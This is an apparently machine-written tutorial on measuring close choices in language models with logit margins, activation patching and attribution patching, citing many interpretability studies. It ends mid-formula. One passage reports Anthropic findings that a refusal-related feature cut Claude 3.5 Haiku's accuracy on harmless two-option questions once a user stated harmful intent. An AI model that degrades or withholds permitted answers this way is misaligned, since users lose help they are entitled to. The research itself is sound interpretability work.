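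The researcher also has to decide where an answer ends. Huang and Liu count an answer as 17 if a non-digit follows the 7. Without such a rule, the probability of answering 1 would include the probability of every answer from 10 to 19. Their rule still counts "17.5" as 17 and leaves out "seventeen". When an option has several acceptable forms, the researcher can add up their probabilities before taking the logarithm. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up probabilities this way for a task in which any later year is a correct completion.

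Summing log probabilities over tokens favors shorter answers, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. Single-token labels avoid this but are subject to the label bias described above.

Whatever the format, the researcher should check how much of the model's total probability the listed answers receive. Zhang and colleagues found a fault this way in AnyJev's prompts for OpenAI's gpt-oss model. The prompt ended one marker too early, before the point where the model would give its answer. The option labels received almost none of the probability, yet the highest-scoring label still looked like a plausible answer.

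With more than two options, there is a margin for every pair, and the right summary depends on the question. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has ten possible answers and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine from the logit of the original answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options. Such measures show whether an intervention favors an answer over the other options on average. How close the choice is to flipping depends on the margin over the runner-up, which can be small even when the margin over the mean is large. If four options have logits of 5, 4.9, 0 and 0, the first is 3.4 nats above the mean of the others but only 0.1 above the runner-up. An intervention can also help an answer against one rival and hurt it against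 another, as happened to 17 in the number study.

The margin between two options may change when a third is added. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both of the others and measured how far the odds between the original two moved. Their index equals 1 if the odds stay the same. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12. For a single comparison, those scores would mean shifts of about 0.2 and 2.7 nats, respectively. A pair that is near-tied on its own could therefore have a clear winner in a longer list.

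### Rounding and sampling

Many models run in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart. If the software stores logits of about 20 in this format, it can record a true margin of 0.05 only as a multiple of 0.125, such as 0 or 0.125. Near-tied pairs therefore need a more precise format, at least for the final logits. Rounding in earlier layers can matter too, so running the whole model at higher precision is better if memory allows.

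Huang and Liu ran their main comparisons in 32-bit precision. On the near-tied prompt, separately computed margins differed by less than 0.00005 nat. They still treated effects of 0.05 nat or less as unresolved, a practical cutoff, not a test of statistical significance. Different software can also produce different logits from the same weights and prompt. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) examines this problem for the programs that train a model and those that run it. Repeating some measurements with another program or batch size helps estimate this noise, and any claimed effect should be clearly larger than the noise.

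How the software picks the answer matters as well. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a margin of 0.01 and a margin of 10 both produce A every time. A hundred identical greedy answers show only that the margin is positive. When the software samples, it usually divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, T, and the probability becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

At a margin of 0.2, the model outputs A 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.1. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

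For models whose logits are not public, the researcher has to estimate the margin from sampled answers. If the model chooses A in k of n samples at temperature T, the estimated margin is T × ln(k/(n − k)). At a tie and a temperature of 1, the standard error of this estimate is about 2/√n, which is 0.2 nat with 100 samples and 0.05 nat with 1,600. At a margin of 5, there is about an even chance that 100 samples contain no B, and the formula then gives infinity. Settings that remove unlikely tokens before sampling can also make a modest preference look like a certainty, so the researcher should turn them off.

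If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the margin at the answer depends on that text. A single run gives the margin for only one line of reasoning, so the researcher needs many runs to describe the model's choice. Reasoning also doesn't reliably remove the slot bias. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain themselves before answering, the average bias grew in all four. It rose from 0.2 to 2.6 nats in Llama 3.1 8B and changed direction in Qwen3-8B.

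### Where current practice comes from

The preference for logit differences owes much to a 2023 comparison by Zhang and Nanda, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. At the time, patching studies used different measures and different ways of making the recipient prompt, with little evidence about whether the choice mattered. Zhang and Nanda compared three measures. One was the probability of the correct answer and another was the logit difference between the correct and the incorrect answer. The third was the KL divergence, which compares the full output distributions of two runs:

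KL = Σ P_clean(i) × ln(P_clean(i) / P(i))

The sum covers every token i, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

In one test, Zhang and Nanda used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found two attention heads that work against the correct name. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right completion, and patched in each head's activation from the original sentence. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability missed one. The altered prompt had already reduced the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03, barely more than the drop needed for detection.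 When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005 and this measure missed both heads, but logit difference still detected them.

The choice of measure also changed where a fact seemed to be processed. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers at each token of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower". The last token of the subject had 4.3 times the total effect of the middle tokens when they measured probability, and 1.2 times when they measured logit difference.

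Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting the input. One replaced key words with similar ones, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, and the other added random noise to the vectors of those words. For factual recall, noise made the peak effect in the middle MLP layers two to five times higher than word replacement did. Noise also disturbed the model's normal processing. In the name task, the heads that copy the answer normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Under noise, they gave the two names nearly equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered the full logit difference after word replacement but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended word replacement and logit difference, though they had tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters.

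Later work has largely kept both recommendations. Bhattacharyya and Wein swap "so" for "yet" and report the normalised logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but they warn that a patch that simply damages the model can push both answers towards equal probability. They therefore recommend checking each answer's own logit or log-probability. If the donor's margin is 3 and the recipient's is −3, such a patch brings the margin to 0 and gives a normalised score of 0.5. With a near-tied pair, the damage may barely change the margin. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches choices between short-term and long-term options in both directions and reports the log-probability of both answers alongside the logit difference.

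*Beyond Patching* reintroduces probability as a second measure, partly because other tokens can take up much of the total probability. The logit difference does not change when this happens, even if the model would name neither option. Probability is also less misleading near a tie than it was in Zhang and Nanda's experiments. Between margins of −0.5 and 0.5, the slope p(1 − p) stays between 0.235 and 0.25, so changes in probability are almost proportional to changes in the margin. The logit difference becomes important when the two prompts are far apart on opposite sides of the tie.

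KL divergence is a poor main measure for a close choice because it doesn't show which option gained and is close to zero for small shifts. When two options are tied, shifting the margin between them by d nats gives a KL divergence of about d²/8, so a shift of 0.1 nat gives about 0.001. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that KL divergence can also be small when the log-probabilities of rare tokens change a lot. KL divergence is more useful for checking whether a patch disturbed the rest of the output while it moved the margin.

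## Swapping activations to find where the choice is settled

In activation patching, a researcher changes one part of a model's internal state at a time and observes the decision margin. This can show where in the network a difference between two prompts begins to affect the choice.

In an invented example, a model has to pick a kayak or a parrot as a gift for someone who lives near a river. A second prompt is identical except that the person lives near a forest. The kayak's margin over the parrot is 0.2 nats in the river prompt and −1.0 nats in the forest prompt. The aim is to find the activations that cause this 1.2-nat difference.

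### The procedure

1. Run the river prompt, record its margin and save its activations. This is the donor run.
2. Run the forest prompt and record its margin. This is the recipient run.
3. Choose a layer, a token position and a component, for example the attention output of layer 12 at the last token.
4. Run the forest prompt again, but replace the chosen activation with the saved one and let all later layers compute as usual.
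5. Subtract the recipient's original margin from the patched margin. The difference, in nats, is the effect of the patch.
6. Swap the roles, so that the forest prompt is the donor and the river prompt is the recipient.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 with the kayak and the parrot in the opposite order, and average the effects.
8. Repeat the whole procedure for other layers, positions, components and contrast pairs.

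The average in step 7 has to follow the option, not the slot, so that any shift towards slot A cancels out.

If a patch leaves the output unchanged, *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere. This is a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong when two components work together, so the procedure patches in both directions.

### Patching in both directions

In tasks with a right answer, denoising means copying an activation from the clean prompt, where the model shows the behaviour under study, into the corrupted prompt. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it. Noising means copying an activation from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. If the behaviour disappears, the activation was necessary to maintain it.

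Neither prompt in a near-tied pair is the clean one, so whether a patch counts as denoising or noising depends on which choice the researcher is studying. Copying activations from the river prompt to the forest prompt is denoising if the question is why the model picks the kayak, but noising if the question is why it picks the parrot. Naming the direction by the two prompts, as in "river to forest", is clearer.

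Suppose that attention heads X and Y both respond to the word "river" and together account for 1 nat of the gap. Patching X alone gives different results depending on how the two heads combine:

| How X and Y combine | Effect of copying X from river to forest | Effect of copying X from forest to river |
|---|---|---|
| A later neuron needs both | 0 | −1.0 |
| Either one is enough | +1.0 | 0 |
| Their contributions add up | +0.5 | −0.5 |

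When a later neuron needs both heads, copying X into the forest run changes nothing because Y still has its forest value, while removing X from the river run erases the whole nat. When either head is enough, copying X into the forest run restores the whole nat, and removing it from the river run changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe both cases, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the case of contributions that add up. Its proofs cover circuits of any size built from these three kinds of combination. Noising misses some components where either one is enough, denoising misses some where all are needed, and both find every component whose contributions add up. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss a component that matters. Backup components, which take over when another component fails, can hide a necessary component in the same way.

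"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Copying the neuron's value into a run with random words restores "Prize" because that value already reflects both words, but copying the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. A late component can therefore pass a sufficiency test just because it carries the result of earlier computation, and the patch would not reveal where that computation happened.

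### Equal movements, unequal flips

Flips can make the two directions look different even when the patch has the same size of effect in both. In the gift example, a patch could move the margin by 0.5 nat in either direction but flip the choice in only one.

- Copying from forest to river takes the margin from 0.2 to −0.3, so the model switches from the kayak to the parrot.
- Copying from river to forest takes the margin from −1.0 to −0.5, so the model still names the parrot.

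A researcher who counted flips would call the activation necessary but not sufficient for choosing the kayak. But the effects are the same size, as they would be if the activation simply added its contribution to the margin. If the margins had started at 1.0 and −0.2, the same researcher would have called the activation sufficient but not necessary. Only effects of different sizes in nats, like the 0 and −1.0 in the table, are evidence that the activation works jointly with something else.

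The effects should also keep their signs. Some components push against the option the model ends up choosing, and copying them from the river run would move the forest margin away from the kayak. Taking absolute values before averaging would hide this and also turn random scatter around zero into an apparent effect.

### From coarse to fine

A model has too many components to start with the smallest ones. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, patching one layer and position at a time. Each patch replaces everything the model has computed at that position up to that layer, so it is likely to catch any relevant information there.

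Two patches in this sweep are guaranteed to give a full effect. Before the first layer, the two gift prompts differ only in the vector for "river" or "forest", so copying that vector turns one prompt into the other. After the last layer, the margin depends only on the vector at the last token, so copying that vector reproduces the donor's margin. The informative results come from the layers in between, where the effect fades at the changed word and appears at later positions.

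Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) traced such a movement in *Test, then Route*. They gave Google's Gemma-3-4B a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. Patching the residual stream at the new number changed up to 83% of answers at layers 14 and 15, but none by layer 20. Patching at the last token changed nearly every answer at layers 20 to 22. Attention must therefore have moved the result of the comparison from the number to the last token between layers 15 and 20.

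The researcher next patches attention outputs and MLP outputs separately around the layers where the effect appears, then tests the individual heads of any attention output that carries the effect, or the neurons of any MLP output that does. Path patching can then show how these components are connected. An ordinary patch affects everything later in the network, but path patching lets the change reach only one chosen component. This distinguishes a head that changes the margin directly from one that only changes the input of a later head.

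Finer sweeps soon take a lot of computation. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads. With two directions and two option orders, a single contrast pair needs 4,096 patched runs, even if the researcher patches only one position. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) screens the heads first. It scores each head by how much its weighted activations differ between the two prompts, and again with a standard pruning method. It discards a head only if both scores are low, and applies path patching to the rest. This cut the number of candidate heads by 56% on average and the computation by about 60% to 93%. But screening can lose relevant heads, since in GPT-2 small the difference-based score alone kept only 86% of the heads that full path patching had found. Neurons are far more numerous than heads, so researchers usually use gradient estimates for them.

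The effect of patching a group of components can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In Gemma-3-12B, Thavarasa and Sukumar patched all the heads in a band of late layers and recovered only 9% of the difference between donor and recipient. Patching only ten of those heads recovered 58%. The other heads must have counteracted these ten, so a layer or band with a weak overall effect can still contain components with strong effects.

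### How models answer with a letter

Many prompts present close choices as a lettered list, so the model has to both choose an option and produce its letter. These two steps can happen at different positions and layers.

In an earlier study, *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found where models produce the answer letter. They took questions that a model answered correctly and moved the right answer to another slot, which changed the correct letter. They then copied the residual stream at the last token from one version to the other, layer by layer. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model, the predicted letter switched at layer 24, and they used further patches to trace this effect to a single attention head. In all three models they studied, one to three middle layers were responsible. Later layers mostly raised the probability of the letter already selected.

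When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first raised the probability of A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. With these labels, patching changed the answer decisively only from layer 29 onward. Layer 29 also stood out when the right answer stayed in the same slot but the labels changed from letters to digits. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the chosen option and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

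These patches were all at the last token, so they could not show whether the model had settled on an option earlier. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) looked at earlier positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from an activation, on elementary science questions. In the middle layers, a probe could already identify the winning option at the line break after the last option. When they shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, the activation at that line break still predicted the winner's place in the list but no longer its letter. Close to the answer, the activation predicted the letter but not the place. They explain this as the model first selecting the content and later binding it to a letter.

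A probe can only show that the information is present. Wong and colleagues therefore patched the line break after each option, using a direction that tracks whether the option is correct. They copied only the activation's value along that direction and left the rest of the vector unchanged. In one of their tasks, the prompt states that an object is white and asks for its color. Suppose "white" is option A in the donor and option B in the recipient. There are two ways to match the options:

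- A content-aligned patch copies from "white" to "white", although the letters differ.
- A symbol-aligned patch copies from option A to option A, although the texts differ.

A score of 0 means the logit of the donor's answer stayed at its recipient value, and a score of 1 means it reached its donor value. Symbol-aligned patches scored 0.75 and 0.87 in Llama and 0.38 and 0.45 in Qwen, depending on whether the recipient had the options or the letters swapped. Content-aligned patches scored between −0.28 and 0.05.

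The design explains at least part of this contrast, which Wong and colleagues take as a sign that the correctness signal is tied to the symbol. "White" is correct in both prompts, so its correctness value should be similar in both, and copying it should change little. Copying from option A to option A puts a high value on an option that is wrong in the recipient prompt. The result therefore shows that the model tends to name whichever option has the high value, which is evidence that the value affects the choice.

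Replacing the whole vector gave less consistent results than replacing a single direction. In Llama, when the recipient had the options swapped, a symbol-aligned patch of the whole vector scored 0.18, compared with 0.75 for the single direction. The rest of the vector represents an option that does not match the text around it, which may disrupt later processing. The same whole-vector patch scored 0.91 in Qwen, so any disruption depends on the model.

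Wong and colleagues also patched the directions that their probes used to identify the winner. The patch had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, but a strong effect at the final token before the answer. The evidence for an early decision therefore comes mainly from the probes, while the patches give direct evidence for the late step. Both models are small, and every question had a right answer. When a question has no right answer, a model may not settle on an option so early.

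### Telling a preference from a letter

For near-tied pairs, a patch at the last token may find the components that produce the answer letter rather than those that determine the preference. Suppose the kayak is option A and the parrot is option B. Copying a late activation from the forest run changes the answer from A to B, but the same component might do this for any question whose answer is B.

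Averaging over option order doesn't solve this. When the options swap places, the donor's letter changes too, so a component that carries only the letter still appears to favor the parrot in both orders. The researcher needs donors whose preferred option and letter would push the model toward different answers.

Thavarasa and Sukumar used this approach in their rule task. One donor prompt kept the number greater than 5 but changed the rule's answer for large numbers from "dog" to "cat". An activation that carries the result of the comparison should leave the recipient's answer at "dog", while one that carries the answer word should change it to "cat". In Gemma-3-4B, patching from this donor changed none of the answers at layers 20 to 22 and 99% of them at layer 23, so being off by one layer would have led to the wrong conclusion about what the activation contained. The early stage met their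 criterion in 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six languages.

In the gift example, let the recipient be the river prompt with the kayak as option A, and assume that the model has no slot bias. The recipient's margin of A over B is 0.2 nat. If a patch transfers everything that an activation carries, the new margins are:

| Donor prompt | If the activation carries the preference | If it carries the letter |
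|---|---|---|
| Forest, same order | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| River, options swapped | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Forest, options swapped | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The donor needs to be the forest prompt with the options swapped, because the margin then moves in opposite directions under the two explanations. The forest prompt with the options in the same order can't distinguish them. In a real model the effects will be partial and there will be some slot bias, so the researcher should compare the margin after each patch with the margins in its own donor and recipient runs. Patching earlier positions, such as the word "river" or the end of each option, also reduces the risk of finding only the letter.

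### A controlled design: when models ask for help

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled patching experiment on choices of this kind. Models could answer a four-option question themselves or consult an expert and lose points for waiting. A correct answer earned one point. At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with a lower score than answering wrongly itself. All seven models in the main experiment still asked for help, in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Several of them asked more often when the penalty was small than when there was none.

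You et al. used patching to look for the internal states behind such changes in Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B-it and SmolLM3-3B. The donor and recipient contained the same question but different terms for consulting the expert. The margin was the log-probability of asking minus that of the most probable answer option.

They chose where to patch before the main test. On 128 calibration questions, they scanned eight layers at three positions: the number that gives the cost, the end of the terms and the last token of the prompt. They fixed one layer at the cost number and one at the last token. At the last token, they excluded the final tenth of the network's depth, where a patch would mostly copy a finished answer. The main test used 512 questions from a different collection, once with the original terms and once with new wording and numbers. As with the selection of near-tied pairs, using new questions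 removes any advantage a site gained by luck in the scan.

For each question, the adjusted effect was

effect = (patched margin − original margin) − (randomly perturbed margin − original margin)

The random perturbation had the same norm, or length, as the patch it was compared with, so subtracting its effect removes the movement that any disturbance of that size would cause. You et al. averaged the result over questions and two orders of the answer labels, and repeated the test in the opposite direction. They also replaced activations with themselves, which should leave the margin unchanged, so any effect would point to a programming error or numerical noise.

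The experiment had 36 comparisons, one for each combination of three models, two positions, three changes in the terms and two versions of the test. A comparison counted as a success only if it produced effects in the predicted direction both ways and both effects remained statistically significant after a correction for the 72 tests. Of the 36 comparisons, 18 met this standard.

Introducing a cost had a reproducible effect at both the cost number and the last token in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. Describing the cost as a waiting time had a reproducible effect at the last token in all three models, but not at the cost number. The results at the cost number are stronger evidence that the model's response to the terms passes through the patched activation, because that position comes well before the answer. At the last token, the patch may have transferred the tendency to produce the label for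 asking. Rotating the labels between questions does not rule this out, because the donor and recipient for each question use the same labels.

Some patches could not have worked. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse information that earlier layers computed for attention, so from layer 23 on, later computation uses the residual stream only at the last position. A patch at any other position from that layer on has no effect, even if the activation contains the relevant information. Researchers therefore need to check the architecture before they interpret a null result.

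The study did not select near-tied questions, so it can't show how often these activations would settle a close choice. But its design can be applied directly to such questions, because its main measure was the change in the margin.

### Other controls

A random perturbation is a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction that matters. Thavarasa and Sukumar found that patching along a learned direction for the comparison recovered 67% of the gap, while a random direction of equal length recovered 3%. They also used the activation from an unrelated prompt of the same kind, which is a stricter control because it is a natural activation with its own content. It changed only about 4% of answers.

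An answer counted as changed only if "dog" and "cat" together kept at least 30% of the total probability. Without this rule, random vectors appeared to change many answers, because they damaged the output so badly that it meant little which of the two words ranked higher. Near-tied pairs need a similar check, since even slight damage can reverse the order of two close logits.

Patching the same activation into a second prompt can test whether the patch's effect is specific. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) copies an activation from a prompt that states a constraint outright into two others, one where the constraint applies and one where it does not. The criterion, set in advance, was that the patch had to move the margin by more than 1 nat in the first and by no more than 1 nat in the second. That threshold would be too coarse for near-tied pairs, because a patch could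 flip the answer in the second prompt and still pass.

Very small effects should be compared with rounding error. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) studies a model's choices about pain and pleasure. Replacing an activation at layer 15 with its average from pain or pleasure prompts left the margin unchanged at 1.25. Ablation, which removes the activation's information without supplying any from another run, lowered the margin to 1.125, which the paper interprets as a small contribution to the decision. But this difference of 0.125 is one rounding step for bfloat16 logits between 16 and 32. If the software stored the logits in that format, the true change could have been much smaller.

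### Patching between a base and a tuned model

The donor and recipient can also be two versions of a model running the same text. Patching between them tests which of the changes made by training affect the choice. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using 80 pairs of replies in which human raters had preferred one reply to the other. The margin was the log-probability of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one.

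Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model increased this margin, with the largest effect around layer 8 of 16. Inserting random activations or replacing a model's activations with its own had almost no effect. Copying from the base model into the tuned one also changed little, possibly because the tuned model's other layers can make up for a single layer of base activations.

Chaudhury concludes that training concentrated the preference in a few middle layers, but the evidence is limited to one pair of small models and 80 pairs of replies. A separate regression, which Chaudhury cites as confirmation, gave layer 8 a negative coefficient, meaning that larger differences between the two models' activations at that layer went with smaller gains from patching. The reported effect at layer 9 was about 160 in log-probability, summed over whole replies, which is far larger than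 the fraction of a nat that separates the options in a close choice.

The same method could test a close choice more directly. A researcher could give both versions of a model a near-tied prompt with one-token answers and, if their margins differ, patch activations from one version into the other. The tuned model's activations at layer 8, for example, also reflect every change in earlier layers, so the layer with the largest effect would not necessarily be the one that training changed most. To separate these changes, the researcher would have to patch each layer's attention and MLP outputs individually.

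## Estimating the effect of thousands of features at once

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests. This is practical for a thousand attention heads, but not for neurons or sparse-autoencoder features. Google's Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 602,000 neurons. Patching each one at a single token position, in both directions and both option orders, takes 2.4 million runs for one contrast pair. At ten runs per second, that is almost three days. Testing every position takes far longer. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

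Attribution patching estimates all of these effects in one calculation. Some of the estimates are badly wrong, so researchers use them to shortlist components, then measure the effects of those components exactly by patching them.

### The estimate

Let a be a component's activation in the recipient run and a + δ its activation in the donor run, so that δ is the donor value minus the recipient value. Exact patching measures m(a + δ) − m(a), where m is the decision margin. If δ is small, the margin changes roughly in proportion to it. The rate of change is the gradient g, a list with one number for each entry of the activation. Each number is the change in the margin, in nats, per unit of change in that entry. The estimate is therefore

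estimated effect = g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Backpropagation computes the gradient of the margin with respect to every activation in one backward pass. The two ordinary runs supply δ, so one pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the researcher tests. Testing both directions in both option orders takes four forward and four backward passes instead of 2.4 million runs.

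It's still worth estimating the effect in both directions. If a later neuron activates only when two heads are both active, and neither is active in the recipient run, each head's gradient is zero in that run. An estimate in the opposite direction can still detect their effect.

The margin is also a better quantity to differentiate than a log-probability. Suppose two options are tied and a patch raises the margin by 1 nat. The log-probability of the favored option rises by 0.38, but the gradient at the tie gives an estimate of 0.5. The softmax causes this error even if the rest of the network responds linearly, and the log-probability curves most at a tie.

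### The effect of one feature

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as

a = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε

Here b is a constant vector, f₁ is the activation of the first feature, and d₁ is that feature's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction. The last term, ε, is the leftover reconstruction error. If only feature j changes, the activation moves by the change in fⱼ times dⱼ. The estimate for that feature is therefore

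estimated effect of feature j = (donor fⱼ − recipient fⱼ) × (g · dⱼ)

The second factor is the projection of the gradient onto the decoder direction, assuming the direction has length 1. It gives the change in the margin per unit of the feature. For example, if a feature rises from 0.5 in the recipient run to 2.0 in the donor run and the projection is 0.2, the estimated effect is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.30 nat. Most features are inactive in both prompts, so their estimated effect is exactly zero.

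The reconstruction error also differs between the two prompts, so the full estimate for the activation is

g · δ = sum of the feature estimates + g · (donor ε − recipient ε)

Suppose the whole activation has an estimated effect of 0.80 nat and the features add up to 0.55. The remaining 0.25 comes from the error vector, so a list of features alone would leave out almost a third of the effect. Training an autoencoder usually makes the error vector short, but even a short one can move the margin if it points in the direction of the gradient.

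The researcher should also add the saved error back to the reconstruction, so that the unpatched run stays identical to the original. Leaving the error out changes the margin before any patch, which can flip the answer in a near-tied pair. The error then gets its own row in the ranking. If that row is near the top, something the autoencoder did not capture may have caused the choice.

### Cancellation at a tie

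A margin near zero does not mean that every feature has a weak effect. It can be the sum of large contributions in opposite directions. Suppose the margins in the gift example, 0.2 nat in the river prompt and −1.0 in the forest prompt, break down as follows:

| Feature | River | Forest | Difference | Share of river margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor activities | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 1,500% |
| Keeping pets | −2.6 | −2.6 | 0 | −1,300% |
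| Nearby water | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 300% |
| Trees and birds | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −50% |
| Everything else, including the error | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | −350% |
| Total | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 100% |

The shares are meaningless because their denominator is close to zero, which is also why normalised scores fail near a tie. Ranking by share, or by contribution to a single run, also puts the features for outdoor activities and pets at the top, even though they hardly differ between the prompts.

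The researcher should instead rank features by the gradient times the change in activation between the two prompts, as in the formula above, and not by the gradient times the activation itself. Nearby water and trees then come first and explain 1.1 of the 1.2 nats. This ranking explains why the two prompts differ, but not why the choice was close. The large contributions from outdoor activities and pets are part of the reason it was close, and studying them would require a contrast pair that changes them.

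Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary research notes published that November, describes a similar cancellation when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question. The notes examine "answer selection heads", which are attention heads that attend to one of the options and carry its letter forward. Such a head compares a query vector at its own position with a key vector at each earlier position, and a better match gives that position a higher attention score. If the researcher treats the model's rescaling as fixed, the score splits into one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms that involve the reconstruction error. On ordinary questions, a query feature for needing a multiple-choice answer and a key feature for the correct answer together raise the attention to the correct option.

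Anthropic then gave the model 129 questions with two options each, with and without a statement that the user intended harm. Accuracy was 100% without the statement and 48.1% with it. With the statement, the correct-answer feature was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. But a key-side feature for harmful content now combined with a query-side feature for refusing and redirecting, which lowered the attention scores. This pair's interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random feature pairs. As a result, the two options received similar attention, and the wrong one often received slightly more.

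The feature terms show opposing influences on the attention scores. Someone who looked only at the final scores might miss these and conclude that the heads had little information about which option was correct. The account is incomplete because parts of the reconstruction error also interact with the refusal feature in ways that Anthropic has not fully characterised. All the questions had a right answer, so a choice between equally good options may depend on different features.

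### Averaging over contrast pairs

A feature that matters in one contrast pair may not matter in others, so researchers average its estimates over many pairs. They can average the signed estimates or their magnitudes. In this invented example, the two averages put three features in different orders:

| Feature | Effects in four pairs (nats) | Signed average | Average magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
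| Weak but consistent | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Strong but changes direction | 0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Noise | 0.2, −0.15, 0.1, −0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The signed average misses the feature whose effect changes direction, even though that feature has the strongest effect in every pair. The average magnitude finds this feature but ranks the weak, consistent one below noise. Missing the weak feature matters because a consistent effect of 0.1 nat can be enough to settle many choices in near-tied pairs.

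Kramár and colleagues average the magnitudes of estimated effects, although they define a component's true importance by the signed average of its effects. The average magnitude is never smaller than the size of the signed average, so more unimportant components reach the shortlist. Exact patching can remove these later, but it can't recover components left off the shortlist.

In their number study, Huang and Liu used magnitudes for one score and signed averages for another. The neuron they later examined ranked first by one score and 31st by the other, though the two scores also measured different outputs. For a second neuron, patching in the activation from prompts that asked for a number up to 35 had opposite effects under different wordings, and these effects nearly cancelled in the pooled average. The gradient was negative in all twelve prompts, so the neuron's influence on the margin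 probably kept the same direction, while the change in the range raised its activation under some wordings and lowered it under others. Reporting the gradient and the activation change separately can show which of the two reversed.

The signs of effects can be compared across contrast pairs only if every pair uses the same convention for the donor and the margin. Within each pair, the researcher should average the signed effects from the two option orders before taking magnitudes, so that any slot bias cancels. Listing the signed average and the average magnitude across pairs, along with the number of pairs in which the effect was positive, shows whether a feature pushes consistently in one direction or in different directions for different pairs.

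### When a straight line is a poor approximation

Attribution patching assumes that the margin keeps changing at its initial rate. In the earlier example, the feature rose from 0.5 to 2.0 and the projection was 0.2. Suppose the projection falls steadily to 0.04 as the feature rises. Its average is then 0.12, so the true effect is 1.5 × 0.12 = 0.18 nat instead of the estimated 0.30. If the recipient's margin is −0.2, the estimate predicts a flip, but an exact patch leaves the answer unchanged.

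*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found such errors when it compared estimated and exact effects for the connections between components. The estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large. For one outlier, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its donor value, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

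Kramár and colleagues identified two ways the method misses important components. One occurs when attention is saturated, meaning that a head gives almost all its attention to one word. A small change in the head's query then barely affects the attention weights, so the gradient is near zero. But replacing the whole query with the donor's may still redirect the attention. The researchers fix this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

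The other problem is that a single component's direct and indirect effects can cancel in the estimate. Suppose a neuron raises the margin by 1.0 nat directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −1.0 instead of −0.8, the total estimate is zero. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues run the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the magnitudes of the resulting estimates. They call this step GradDrop, and the method with both fixes AtP\*. In tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, AtP\* recovered important components that the plain estimate had ranked too low.

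Integrated gradients is a more general remedy. It samples the gradient at several points between the recipient and donor values and averages the results. With T steps, the estimate is

estimated effect = δ · (1/T) × sum of g(a + ((i − 0.5)/T) δ) for i = 1 to T

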